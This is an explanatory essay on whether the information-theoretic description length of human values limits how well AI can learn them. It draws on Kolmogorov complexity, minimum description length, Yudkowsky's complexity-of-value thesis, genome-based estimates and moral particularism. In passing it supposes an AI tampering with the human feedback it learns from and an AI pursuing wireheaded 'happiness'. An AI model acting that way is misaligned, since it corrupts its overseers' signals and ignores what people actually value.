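# Does the description length of human values limit how well they can be learned?

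## What description length means and what is claimed about human values

The description length of something is the number of bits in a description of it, in a stated language or code. Computer scientists use it to measure complexity, calling something complex if even its shortest description is long. Many writers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, hold that human values are complex in this sense, a claim they call *complexity of value*. If they are right, nobody can write human values into a machine by hand in a few lines of code. The obvious alternative is value learning, inferring what people value from their choices, judgments or statements. Whether a long description also makes values hard to learn is a separate and less settled question, and answering it takes some information theory.

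### The shortest program

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, measure the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. This length is called the object's Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x). A string of 10,000 ones has a very low K because a one-line loop prints it. The first million digits of π look patternless, but they also have a very low K because a short program prints them. For a record of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself.

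The definition for strings extends to functions, which can represent values. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, write K(f) for the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. Let V be a function that takes a description of a situation and returns the verdict that human values give on it. K(V) is then the length of the shortest program that returns that verdict for every situation. This notation doesn't specify whose values V represents or how much those people have reflected on them.

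An object's complexity K depends on the programming language, but its values in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages and not on the object. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with a compiler. They take the shortest Java program that prints x and put in front of it a Java-to-LISP compiler written in LISP. The result is a LISP program that prints x and is longer than the Java program only by the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction.

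The constant hardly matters for long objects, but for short ones it can be larger than the description length itself, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi call a bare statement of the form K(a) = b "not very meaningful". Alignment writers often use 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) as a stand-in for the length of human values, and a compiler between two everyday programming languages is far longer than that. Worse, somebody could invent a language in which a single symbol means "human values". V would then have a very short description, because the whole description would have moved into the compiler. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* describes the same problem for data. A code designed after the fact can assign the observed data the codeword "1", and the remedy is to fix the code before looking. So a claim about K(V) is meaningful only if the language was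 chosen in advance, without human values built into it, and the claimed length is large compared with the constant.

No program can compute K for every string, either. Suppose a million-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is above two million bits. But no program under two million bits can print that string, and this one is only a little over a million bits long. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

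The length of any program that produces the data is an upper bound on K, and for many kinds of data a file compressor such as gzip gives a usable bound. There is no general method for proving that a program is the shortest. The case for the complexity thesis therefore has to rest on failed attempts at short descriptions of human values and on arguments about where values come from, though one short program that got human values right would refute it.

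### Descriptions for a reader who knows something, and descriptions with errors

The length a description needs also depends on what its reader already knows. "Answer in French" is a complete instruction to someone who speaks French, but anyone else would also need a grammar and a dictionary. The conditional description length K(V|θ) is the length of the shortest program for V when the program can also read θ, which could be the weights of a trained language model (the numbers it learned in training). K(V|θ) is never more than a constant above K(V), since a program can ignore θ, and it may be far smaller. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the information a model contains about a task as the difference between the task's description length without the model and its length given the model. They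 apply this definition to tasks such as school mathematics.

They also allow for approximate answers, which learners make do with, whereas Kolmogorov complexity concerns exact reproduction. They fix a distribution of inputs and a scoring function, and define the complexity of a task at performance δ as the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. They point out that reaching 90% accuracy may take far less information than reaching 100%. This is lossy description, as in image files that discard detail viewers are unlikely to notice. Losing detail can even help. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi compressed single objects in this way, using standard compressors in place of the uncomputable K, and found that it removed noise well.

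A program of modest length might therefore agree with most human verdicts about values, with the remaining bits needed for unusual cases. How reassuring this is depends on the distribution of cases and the scoring function used in the definition. The score is an average over a stated distribution, so a program that scores 90% on everyday dilemmas may do much worse on strange ones. The scoring function also has to weight errors by how much they matter, because if it counts all wrong verdicts equally, a single disastrous one barely changes the average.

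### Rules with exceptions

So far the task has been to describe a given V. A learner has only a set of verdicts, probably including some mistakes, and must choose between hypotheses about what produced them. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing. In the simplest version Grünwald gives, the best hypothesis H for data D minimises L(H) + L(D|H), the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data given the hypothesis.

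Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain this "two-part code" as a problem of sending messages. Two people hold the same table of cases, but one copy lacks the last column, which gives the verdicts. The person with the full table could send the column as it stands, at one bit for each yes or no. Or they could send a rule, followed by a list of the cases that the rule gets wrong. With n cases and k exceptions, the list costs

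$$\log_2(n+1) + \log_2\binom{n}{k}$$

bits, where the first term pays for stating how many exceptions there are and the second for stating which of the possible sets of k cases they form. The code pays off only when exceptions are rare. On a table of 14 cases, nine of them positive, Quinlan and Rivest get 14.87 bits for the column, slightly more than the 14 bits for sending it raw.

Suppose there are two candidate rules for 1,000 yes/no moral verdicts. A crude rule takes 50 bits to state and gets 2% of the verdicts wrong, while a more detailed rule takes 150 bits and gets 0.5% wrong.

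| Verdicts | Rule | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | crude, 50 bits | 20 | 148 | 198 |
| 1,000 | detailed, 150 bits | 5 | 53 | 203 |
| 10,000 | crude, 50 bits | 200 | 1,423 | 1,473 |
| 10,000 | detailed, 150 bits | 50 | 463 | 613 |

Using either rule makes the message much shorter than sending the column raw. With 1,000 verdicts, the crude rule gives a slightly shorter message than the detailed one, but with 10,000 verdicts and the same error rates, it gives a much longer one. The sender transmits the rule only once, while the bits needed for exceptions grow with the number of verdicts, at about 0.14 bits per verdict under the crude rule and 0.05 under the detailed one. The detailed rule takes 100 more bits to state, and it saves that many on exceptions by around 1,050 verdicts. More data therefore justifies a longer rule, and someone who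 follows MDL with too few verdicts will choose the crude rule even if the detailed one is closer to the truth.

MDL's preference for short hypotheses is a strategy for inference, which Grünwald says is useful "even if the environment is not simple at all". But the strategy does depend on how one counts the bits of a hypothesis. A code length of L bits corresponds to a prior probability of $2^{-L}$, so choosing a code for hypotheses amounts to deciding in advance which ones are plausible. Quinlan and Rivest warn that a wasteful code for hypotheses leads to hypotheses that are too small. Shaw and colleagues note that in neural networks, the choice of prior over the weights in effect fixes the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another when both fit the data.

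### The complexity of value thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gives the standard statement of the thesis in *Complexity of value*, a wiki article last updated in April 2016. He imagines an AI that must be complete when it is built, with no further chance to look at humans. He argues that for such an AI to do the right things, its preferences must contain a large amount of data "in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense", and that an AI with a simple goal would not do acceptably right things. This goes further than the orthogonality thesis, according to which an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with good goals being as easy to write down as bad ones, but complexity of value is not.

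Yudkowsky's main evidence is a list by the moral philosopher William Frankena, whose *Ethics* (second edition, 1973) is cited in Yudkowsky (2011), *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. Frankena listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, just distribution, freedom, peace, adventure, novelty and a good reputation. Yudkowsky expects most attempts to shorten the list to fail in the same way as the claim that freedom matters only because free people are happier. He argues that an agent with great power that cared only about happiness would have no use for freedom, because it could fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness. Freedom serves happiness only as long as better means are unavailable. He concludes that the list does not fit in a page of Python code.

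Yudkowsky splits the argument into three sub-propositions, which together with orthogonality would imply the thesis.

*Intrinsic complexity* is the claim that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. He illustrates it by imagining people trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a human in a simulated world. Its teachers then have to explain that relationships should be real, not hallucinated, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something that nobody could have derived from the earlier ones.

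*Incompressibility* is the proposition that attempts to reduce all this to one elegant principle fail. Yudkowsky thinks Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure failed in this way. In Arbital's *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property*, he suggests that people keep trying because the brain computes how good something is and delivers the result as a single quantity, so goodness feels simple however long the computation is.

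*Fragility* is the claim that a nearly correct specification can be nearly worthless. With 950 of the 1,000 bytes in place, an AI might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for instance because the missing bytes specified that somebody conscious has to be there to enjoy the good life. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to their friend. If fragility holds, a lossy description of values is not good enough once a powerful system acts on it.

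Yudkowsky's thesis is only that there is no simple *and non-meta* solution. In a comment under Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a copy of the same article, he explains that a "meta" solution adds a level of indirection. Examples are an AI that learns values from labelled examples and asks about the ambiguous ones, and an AI that models what its users mean. His 2017 page *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* argues that all the complexity of value must in some sense be inside human brains, so a rule that takes a description of the world, humans included, and returns their values might be quite short. He sees no strong reason to think otherwise, at least where the rule only has to identify a limited task, though he adds that nobody had yet proposed a satisfactory version even in principle. Two difficulties are that humans make mistakes and that an AI could tamper with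 the signals they send it. In symbols, K(V) is large on his view, while K(V|humans) may be small. The thesis is therefore not an argument against value learning, and Yudkowsky gives it as the reason value learning is necessary.

A second qualification concerns computing time, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure. Yudkowsky grants that a tiny program might pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories until a species like ours turned up, in which case K(V) would be small. He excludes such programs because they would need absurd amounts of computation and would create and discard billions of thinking species on the way. The thesis is therefore about descriptions that are short enough to write and feasible to run, which is a weaker and more plausible claim than one about K(V) itself.

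To explain why values would lack a short description, Yudkowsky contrasts them with factual reasoning, which ideally has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Natural selection shaped humans to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, and this gave them enough of that core to work out general relativity much later. An AI trained on many factual problems should likewise get better at factual problems it has never met. The thesis matters for learning because, if values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on problems A, B and C may fail on a very different problem D. But the contrast restates the thesis more than it supports it, since someone who believes in a single moral principle would dispute that values have no core.

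### The counting argument

Yudkowsky expects every short principle to fail mainly because of a counting argument. Most 1,000-byte strings do not compress, whatever method one tries. He writes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 compress to 990 bytes.

The figure is true but far too weak. A thousand bytes are 8,000 bits, so there are $2^{8000}$ strings of that length. There are fewer than $2^{7921}$ descriptions of 990 bytes (7,920 bits) or less, and each describes only one string. So fewer than 1 string in $2^{79}$, or less than one in 600 billion trillion, compresses that far. A figure of about 1 in 1,024 fits a saving of ten *bits*.

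Getting the number right does not help the argument much, because the count shows that a string is almost certainly incompressible if it was picked by tossing coins, and plenty of real data was not produced that way. Grünwald gives the examples of a table of heights and falling times, which can be compressed using Newton's law, and English text, which can be compressed using a grammar. The digits of π look random but have almost no complexity. Human values came from evolution, upbringing and culture, none of which produces strings at random.

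The 1,000 bytes also present a problem. If they are the shortest specification of value, they are incompressible by definition and the count adds nothing. If they are only one specification that works, the question is still whether they can be compressed.

The argument still supports a point about the burden of proof, because a short principle picked blindly would almost certainly miss human values. But Bentham based his principle on what he thought he saw in people. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "no central demonstration" that all such proposals must fail, and that a definite answer would require settling what makes a value claim true.

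The older LessWrong Wiki has a better argument, based on how values arose. Natural selection turned many separate pressures into separate drives, and each drive now operates on its own, whether or not it still serves its original function. Nothing in that process would make the drives reducible to one another. This is a reason to expect several values instead of one, but it doesn't establish how many bits are needed to describe them. The page also says that the morally relevant values might be a small and manageable subset of everything people care about.

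The thesis does not require values to be fully incompressible. English text compresses well, but the compressed version of a long book is still long. If values are like English, they have plenty of structure but still no one-page description. The thesis is wrong only if values are like π, whose digits can all be generated by a short program.

### Bytes that leave no trace in the data

Yudkowsky also foresees trouble if the thesis is right and values have to be learned. The labelled data may lack the distinctions that would give each of the 1,000 bytes a chance to cast "an unambiguous causal shadow", and if values are fragile, 50 ambiguous bytes would be very bad. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, so up to $2^{400}$ different specifications could fit the labels equally well.

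In a two-part code, a clause is worth adding to a rule only if it removes exceptions. Take the clause that somebody conscious has to be present, and suppose that every labelled example of a good life has a conscious person in it, as examples drawn from human experience would. The rule then gives the same verdicts on all the data with or without the clause. Since the clause adds bits and removes no exceptions, a learner that follows MDL leaves it out. More examples of the same kind would not change this, because only a labelled case with nobody conscious in it could distinguish the two rules.

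## How many bits human values might take

Yudkowsky's figure of 1,000 bytes is only a placeholder, and nobody knows the real one. Since no general method can prove that a program is the shortest, people rely on upper bounds and guesses, which range from a few hundred kilobytes to over a hundred terabytes. These estimates differ mostly because they measure different things.

### The genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits, so the whole sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. That is an upper limit on what a person inherits through DNA. It is a loose limit for anything to do with motivation, because the same DNA also builds livers and immune systems, and natural selection doesn't maintain most of it. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) looked for stretches where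 selection removes insertions and deletions, and the 8.2% it reports is about 64 megabytes. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023) compared 240 mammal species and found about 13% under some constraint and 3.53% under strong constraint, or roughly 100 and 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky had also arrived at 25 megabytes in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He argued that once a mammal has about 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes, copying errors destroy genetic information as fast as selection can restore it. His simulation did not show this, and he advised readers not to cite the calculation. The match with the 2023 figure is probably a coincidence, since the 3.53% depends on where the researchers set a statistical cut-off.

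DNA also needs a cell to read it. Commenters on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, a LessWrong post by Malmesbury that compares genomes with software, point out that an alien with only the sequence could not build a human. This is the compiler problem again, because the genome is a program for a cell, and a computer would first need a simulation of the cell's chemistry to run it. One commenter guesses that the simulation would add at most 1 to 10 megabytes of code, which would hardly change the bound.

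In a comment on Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety, guessed that the brain's innate reward circuitry, which makes sugar pleasant and pain unpleasant, might take thousands of lines of pseudocode. At 40 characters a line, 5,000 lines would be 200 kilobytes. But people write pseudocode for readers who already know what "hungry" or "face" means, so this description length is conditional on that knowledge.

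A commenter on Malmesbury's post gives an example of what one of these lines might contain: if malnourished, burn less energy on keeping warm. In the brain, this is a connection between two particular groups of neurons. Chemistry alone doesn't make this connection more likely than countless useless ones, such as one that causes goosebumps when malnourished, so some stretch of DNA must specify it. The whole body has only about 25,000 genes, so there can't be very many lines like that.

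### What experience adds

In his comment, Byrnes also estimates that describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions of lines. He likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and thousands of other things, and he has no separate gene for each. Genes for taste help explain why he likes the chocolate, while an experience such as a first kiss by the river would have made him like the river more.

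The main objection to estimating the length of human values from the genome is that values also depend on experience. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, another LessWrong post, argues that people's values are learnable only because evolution shaped motivation through a few narrow channels. A commenter replies that the length of a reward function is a poor bound on the length of the values it trains into a mind, because those values also depend on the mind's experience, which has a very long description. Similarly, machine learning code is often far smaller than the weights it produces.

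Let G be a person's genome and E a complete record of everything else that shaped their brain, including chance events during its growth. If their values V are what the inherited machinery makes of E, then

$$K(V \mid E) \le |G| + c \qquad \text{but only} \qquad K(V) \le |G| + K(E) + c,$$

where |G| is the length of the genome in bits and c covers the simulated cell. The genome therefore bounds the length of a person's values only for a reader who already has that person's life history.

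Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that a full list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least $10^{15}$ bits, against about $10^9$ for the genome. They conclude, as Zador (2019) had argued in *A critique of pure learning*, that the genome encodes rules for wiring rather than each connection. Simple rules can produce very large networks, so experience need not supply the missing bits. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small network to generate the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits and has 322 times as many parameters. The large network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. So the $10^{15}$ bits are an upper limit, and the number of independent bits that experience adds could be far lower.

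### Whether genes can specify a fear of death

Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) argues that there is probably no way for a gene to target the idea of death in a brain that has not yet learned it, as a gene for fearing death would need to. People learn the concept of death, and it ends up in different neurons in different people, so DNA can't specify a circuit that fires when and only when someone thinks about death. The same is true of thoughts about one's family or about cheating on a partner. Genes can attach circuits to the senses, because the cells of the retina are in predictable places, and Turner has no objection to an innate detector for cute faces. He developed the argument with Quintin Pope, with whom he created shard theory, an account of how crude innate rewards build up a person's values during life.

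Turner estimated about a 3% chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought. He considers whether concepts might settle in reliable positions relative to one another, which would let an innate circuit check the right spot. But people blind from birth also care about others, even though their brains have a very different layout.

One commenter replies that evolution had already built chemical control systems for hunger, danger and reproduction long before brains like ours existed. The newer parts of the brain receive the state of these systems as bodily sensations and learn to predict them. Thinking about an armed stranger then triggers the old fear chemistry, although genes didn't have to specify where that thought is in the brain. Another commenter proposes "proxy matching", in which a crude innate detector picks out roughly the right thing early in life and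 a learned concept then takes over. A chick's detector responds to any large moving thing nearby, which is nearly always a parent. The chick soon learns to recognise its parents, though one raised around a human or a glider may follow the human or glider instead. Turner answers that such examples depend on sights and sounds, which he never said were out of the genome's reach. Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks Turner is arguing from a failure of imagination, since nobody can explain how genes build a hand either.

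The critics are probably right that genes can steer people towards fairly abstract concerns, but this affects the number of bits less than one might expect. Under proxy matching, the chick inherits a short rule, something like "follow the large moving thing", and learns the details of its mother's appearance from the environment. On either view, the innate part is small and doesn't limit the description length of the finished values.

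### Why running time matters

These figures would mean little if computing power were unlimited, because a tiny program might then find human values by re-running evolution, as Yudkowsky grants. A commenter on Malmesbury's post suspects that the shortest program for Microsoft Word would similarly simulate quantum mechanics and then find the programmers who write Word. The shortness of that program wouldn't make Word simple in any sense that matters to a software engineer.

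Useful estimates therefore need a time limit. Let $K^t(V)$ be the length of the shortest program that returns each verdict within t steps. The limit has to be strict. Leonid Levin's alternative adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, which is far too lenient here. A run of $10^{100}$ steps adds only 332 bits, so a program that re-ran evolution would still have a low total. A strict limit also rules out using the genome directly, because the program would have to simulate an embryo and a childhood before it gave its first verdict.

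Language models give an upper bound that respects a time limit, since they answer in seconds. A commenter on the bottleneck post notes that some models with 8 billion parameters have a decent approximation of goodness. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 8 gigabytes, including everything else it stores, so the part concerned with goodness must be much smaller. Eight gigabytes is ten times the size of the genome, but the weights already contain the results of learning, so no one's life history has to be added. The bound applies only to an approximation, such as a model that handles everyday moral questions well, and we don't know how many more bits the remaining cases would take.

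The bound might be thousands of times lower. Researchers have found that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity often control whether it behaves well or badly across many subjects, and writing down a direction takes only a few thousand numbers. Another commenter objects that such a direction works only because the rest of the model already understands goodness. The model may well have a single direction for "elephant" too, but one 16-bit number wouldn't be enough to explain elephants to an alien.

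| Estimate | Size | What it bounds or estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 775 MB | everything a person inherits through DNA |
| Rands and colleagues' 8.2% | 64 MB | the DNA that selection maintains |
| Byrnes, thousands of lines | about 200 KB | innate rewards, for a reader who knows the terms |
| Byrnes, millions or billions of lines | 40 MB to 40 GB | everything one adult likes or wants |
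| Model with 8 billion parameters | 8 GB | an approximation of goodness, and much else |
| Synapses, $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ bits | 12.5 to 125 TB | everything stored in one person's brain |

The conversions from lines to bytes assume 40 characters a line. The lower figure for synapses comes from *Lost in translation*, which counts one bit per synapse and treats that as conservative.

### Stated values, idealised values and outcomes

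These estimates also rest on different definitions of values. Lists of stated values, such as Frankena's, are short because the reader fills in so much. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that most values are implicit, meaning people rely on them without being aware of it. Someone buying a product may consider its price, safety, looks, reliability and bulk, and whether they want to support the seller. Heylighen thinks such considerations multiply without limit. The description is still finite, and the figure for synapses still caps its length, because a finite brain produces all of these choices.

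Many alignment writers care more about the values people would hold after ideal reflection, with more knowledge and time to think. These could be simpler. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on alignment and decision theory, has argued that much of the complexity in a brain may be irrelevant to what its owner really wants, such as how easily that person gets addicted to gambling. The usual reply is that brains hold a great deal of accidental detail, so anyone who expects it all to boil down to something simple needs evidence. Reflection could also make values more complex by adding distinctions. If it is a fixed procedure P that works on a brain B and takes in nothing new, then the result can't be much longer than the two together:

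$$K(V_{\text{ideal}}) \le K(B) + K(P) + c.$$

However, P might take far too long to run, and the 8-gigabyte bound doesn't necessarily apply to more practical methods. Models learn from what people have written, and few of those people had finished reflecting.

Dai also separates the complexity of values from the complexity of the outcomes they favour. He imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with matter arranged for maximum pleasure. The alien seems like an ordinary person as long as he can't fulfil this desire. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up simple, even though his values are at least as complex as a typical human's.

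Dai suspects that people may be a little like the alien. Most human desires are easy to satisfy with a galaxy's worth of resources, and perhaps only a few would still need more. An AI with just those few desires could achieve nearly everything people want, and programmers might be able to write them in by hand. This works only if values add together. If they multiply, so that pleasure is worth nothing without freedom, leaving out a value that needs few resources could make the rest worthless.

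Simple values imply a simple best outcome, at least without a time limit. A program can go through every possible outcome, score each one and print the best, so the shortest description of the best outcome is at most a constant longer than the descriptions of the values and the set of options combined. That search is far too slow to run in practice, so an AI with a simple goal might still build starships and fusion reactors that look complicated.

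### The second person's values

The number of bits also depends on whose values are being described. Once a reader has one person's values, $V_1$, a second person's take only $K(V_2 \mid V_1)$ more bits. There is no good estimate of this number. People may share a set of components and weight them differently, a possibility the bottleneck post takes from work on preference data. With 100 components and 8 bits for each weight, a second person's values would take 800 more bits, or 100 bytes. Miller's view that most fundamental human values are common to most mammals also suggests that the number is small.

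The genetic part is easier to bound. Two people's genomes differ at roughly one base in a thousand. Listing the differences as exceptions, as in a two-part code, takes about 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes, and most of those bits have nothing to do with values. One of shard theory's two developers guesses that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values. That fraction doesn't help narrow down the number of bits, because it could be the same whether people differed by ten bits or ten million.

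Culture adds differences that many people share. A commenter on Turner's post cites a 1966 study of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Among 16 societies, American undergraduates were the most susceptible and needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari saw no illusion. If culture can change how long a line looks, it can presumably change values too. A description could state those differences once per culture and then add each person's own. At 100 bytes each, the personal part for eight billion people would take 800 gigabytes, a hundred times the size of the language model. An AI that served one person would need only that person's 100 bytes.

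## Whether morality has a short pattern: particularism and generalism

Moral verdicts have a description much shorter than a list of cases only if they follow some pattern. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether moral verdicts follow one, though they discuss principles rather than description length. *Moral generalists* hold that moral principles are the best way to understand morality, and *moral particularists* deny this. Bentham was a generalist with a single principle. In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed seven basic duties, such as keeping promises and improving oneself, and held that no general rule settles which duty takes priority when two conflict. Particularists think that no finite list of exceptionless principles covers every truth about right and wrong, as Berker (2007) explains in *Particular Reasons*.

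### Reasons that depend on context

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, bases his case on *holism about reasons*, the claim that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a funny remark. The fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it. If the remark would offend someone, the offence may be a *defeater*, which means that the humour gives no reason to make the remark at all, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an *enabler*, a background condition that lets the humour be a reason. An overly sombre mood that the joke would break is an *intensifier*, because it makes the humour count for more. Circumstances that make it count for less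 are *attenuators*.

Berker gives two more of the particularists' examples. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it. Pleasure is normally a reason to do something, but the pleasure someone gets from torturing a cat counts against the torture. Dancy originally claimed that all reasons can change with context in this way. He has since conceded that a few may be exceptions, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain.

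Generalists such as Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Pekka Väyrynen reply that principles can describe this kind of context dependence. In Richard Holton's example, whether alkaline material is good for a worm compost heap depends on everything else in the heap. It helps if the heap is too acid and does harm if the heap is already alkaline. But a gardener can still work out which conditions the worms need and derive all the rules from those. Schroeder (2007) argues more generally in *A Matter of Principle* that a principle only has to sort the possible cases into those where a fact counts in favour, those where it counts against and those where it doesn't count. Kant may have been a holist of this kind. On one reading, he thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an action only when the happiness is consistent with his supreme principle of morality.

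Dancy answers that even if holism and principles are compatible, any principles that held would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists respond that this depends on what goodness is. If being good is just being a pleasure without malice, then pleasure is a reason in some cases and not in others, and the rule that distinguishes these cases is not accidental. Schroeder suspects that Dancy's real target is the assumption that every reason must derive from something that is a reason in itself, in all circumstances. That assumption could be false even if perfectly general principles held.

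A list of moral principles can supply its own exceptions. In Cullity and Holton's symposium *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity sets out fifteen norms, such as helping people, keeping promises and not forcing anyone to act against their will. Each describes a reason that holds unless a conflict with another norm on the list undermines it. Enjoyment is a reason to do something, but malicious enjoyment isn't, because malice is contrary to the norm of kindness. Similarly, a promise to do something evil gives no reason to keep it. Cullity doesn't say that his list is complete, but he shows that holism needn't make a description of morality much longer, since the norms that generate the exceptions may already be in it.

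### Exceptions without end

Holism alone therefore doesn't establish particularism. As Holton says in his half of the symposium, particularists also need the claim that there are infinitely many moral considerations. They usually support it with what he calls the supersession argument. The argument is that for any principle on which actions with certain features are right, someone can always think of a further feature that would make such an action wrong. The principle must then be amended, the amended principle has its own exception, and so on.

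*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes a sequence of this sort. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that this was wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original verdict. One rule that ranks lives above promises and counts the lives on each side gives all three verdicts. So verdicts can reverse any number of times without requiring a new principle. The supersession argument works only if there is always another exception that no existing principle covers, and a run of examples can't establish that.

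Holton defines particularism as the thesis that no finite set of finite principles, combined with full non-moral descriptions of actions, would entail every true moral verdict about them and no false ones. Holton limits the thesis to finite sets and finite principles because particularists don't mean to deny that infinite ones could capture ethics. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts *supervenience*, the view that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ non-morally. Given supervenience, an infinite list pairing every possible action with its correct verdict would capture all of ethics, and the list could be written as a single infinite principle.

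Holton defends a compromise called *principled particularism*, on which each true verdict follows from some finite set of true principles, but no single such set gives them all. The difficulty is that a valid deduction stays valid when we add a premise, whereas "this is a killing, so you shouldn't do it" seems to fail once we add that the killing is in self-defence. Holton responds by adding a clause called "That's it" to each principle and each argument, meaning that no other true principle and facts supersede the ones in the argument. In a case of self-defence the clause is false, so the simple principle against killing doesn't apply.

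Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, objects that this is viciously circular. Holton admits that he defines "That's it" partly in terms of superseding and superseding partly in terms of "That's it", but he thinks we can understand the two ideas together. "That's it" also creates a more practical problem for computing verdicts. It rules out every exception without listing any, so a program couldn't check whether the clause was true unless the program also contained the exceptions. Holton accepts something close to this, since he thinks principles can justify a verdict but can't provide a procedure for finding one.

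He also compares ethics with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, yet nobody concludes that arithmetic is arbitrary or impossible to learn.

Berker objects that the particularist's notion of a reason is empty. Particularists claim that no finite formula specifies when a fact is a reason or how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. He compares this to a strange version of Newtonian gravity. In the ordinary version, the pull of one body on another depends only on their masses and positions, and the total force on a body is the sum of the separate pulls. In the strange version, each pull can vanish or reverse depending on which other bodies are present, and the pulls add up in some arrangements but combine differently in others. Saying that one body pulls another would then not tell us how the second body would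 move if the other pulls were absent, or even that the pull contributes to the total force in its own direction.

Particularists could give up the claim about how reasons combine, but Berker argues that this would commit them to many exceptionless principles. They could also stop talking about reasons altogether, which he thinks might suit them better. His objection therefore damages the main argument for particularism, but it doesn't show that moral verdicts follow a pattern.

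### Finite learners and endless cases

Another argument for particularism relies on *shapelessness*, the idea that right actions have nothing in common at the non-moral level. Philosophers trace this idea to John McDowell (1981). In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen distinguishes two versions. According to the weak version, the meaning of "right" doesn't include any non-moral pattern, so knowing what the word means isn't enough to find one. This is compatible with utilitarianism, because all right actions might maximise happiness even if "right" doesn't mean "maximises happiness". According to the strong version, no such pattern exists, so no amount of moral theorising could find one. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature. McDowell argued only that supervenience doesn't rule it out.

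Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the strong version must be false because people manage to learn moral words. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Given enough examples, people can apply "right" to new cases, and do so consistently.
2. There is no end to the possible new cases.
3. People are finite and learn from finitely many examples, so they can't have learned the verdict on each case separately.
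4. The best explanation is that right actions have something in common, which people pick up from the examples and then recognise in new cases.
5. So right actions do share a non-moral pattern, even if it is very complicated and nobody can put it into words.

The pattern can be a disjunction. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if some games share one feature, others a second and the rest a third, then all games share the property of having at least one of the three. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, sets out a similar argument that unless moral judgment is magic, it must rest on at least implicit knowledge of regularities that connect the non-moral features of actions with their moral ones.

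Tsu collects four replies to step 4. Jay Garfield argues that finite people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, in which case it is odd that nobody has stated it. This isn't very convincing, because people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

The next two replies offer other explanations of how people apply words. Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. This suggests that they compare cases with a typical example instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. John Horty explains competence in terms of *defaults*, which are rules that hold unless something overrides them. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we infer that it flies, but we withdraw the inference when we learn that it is a penguin. If moral concepts work in either of these ways, people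 can judge new cases without knowing any feature that all right actions have.

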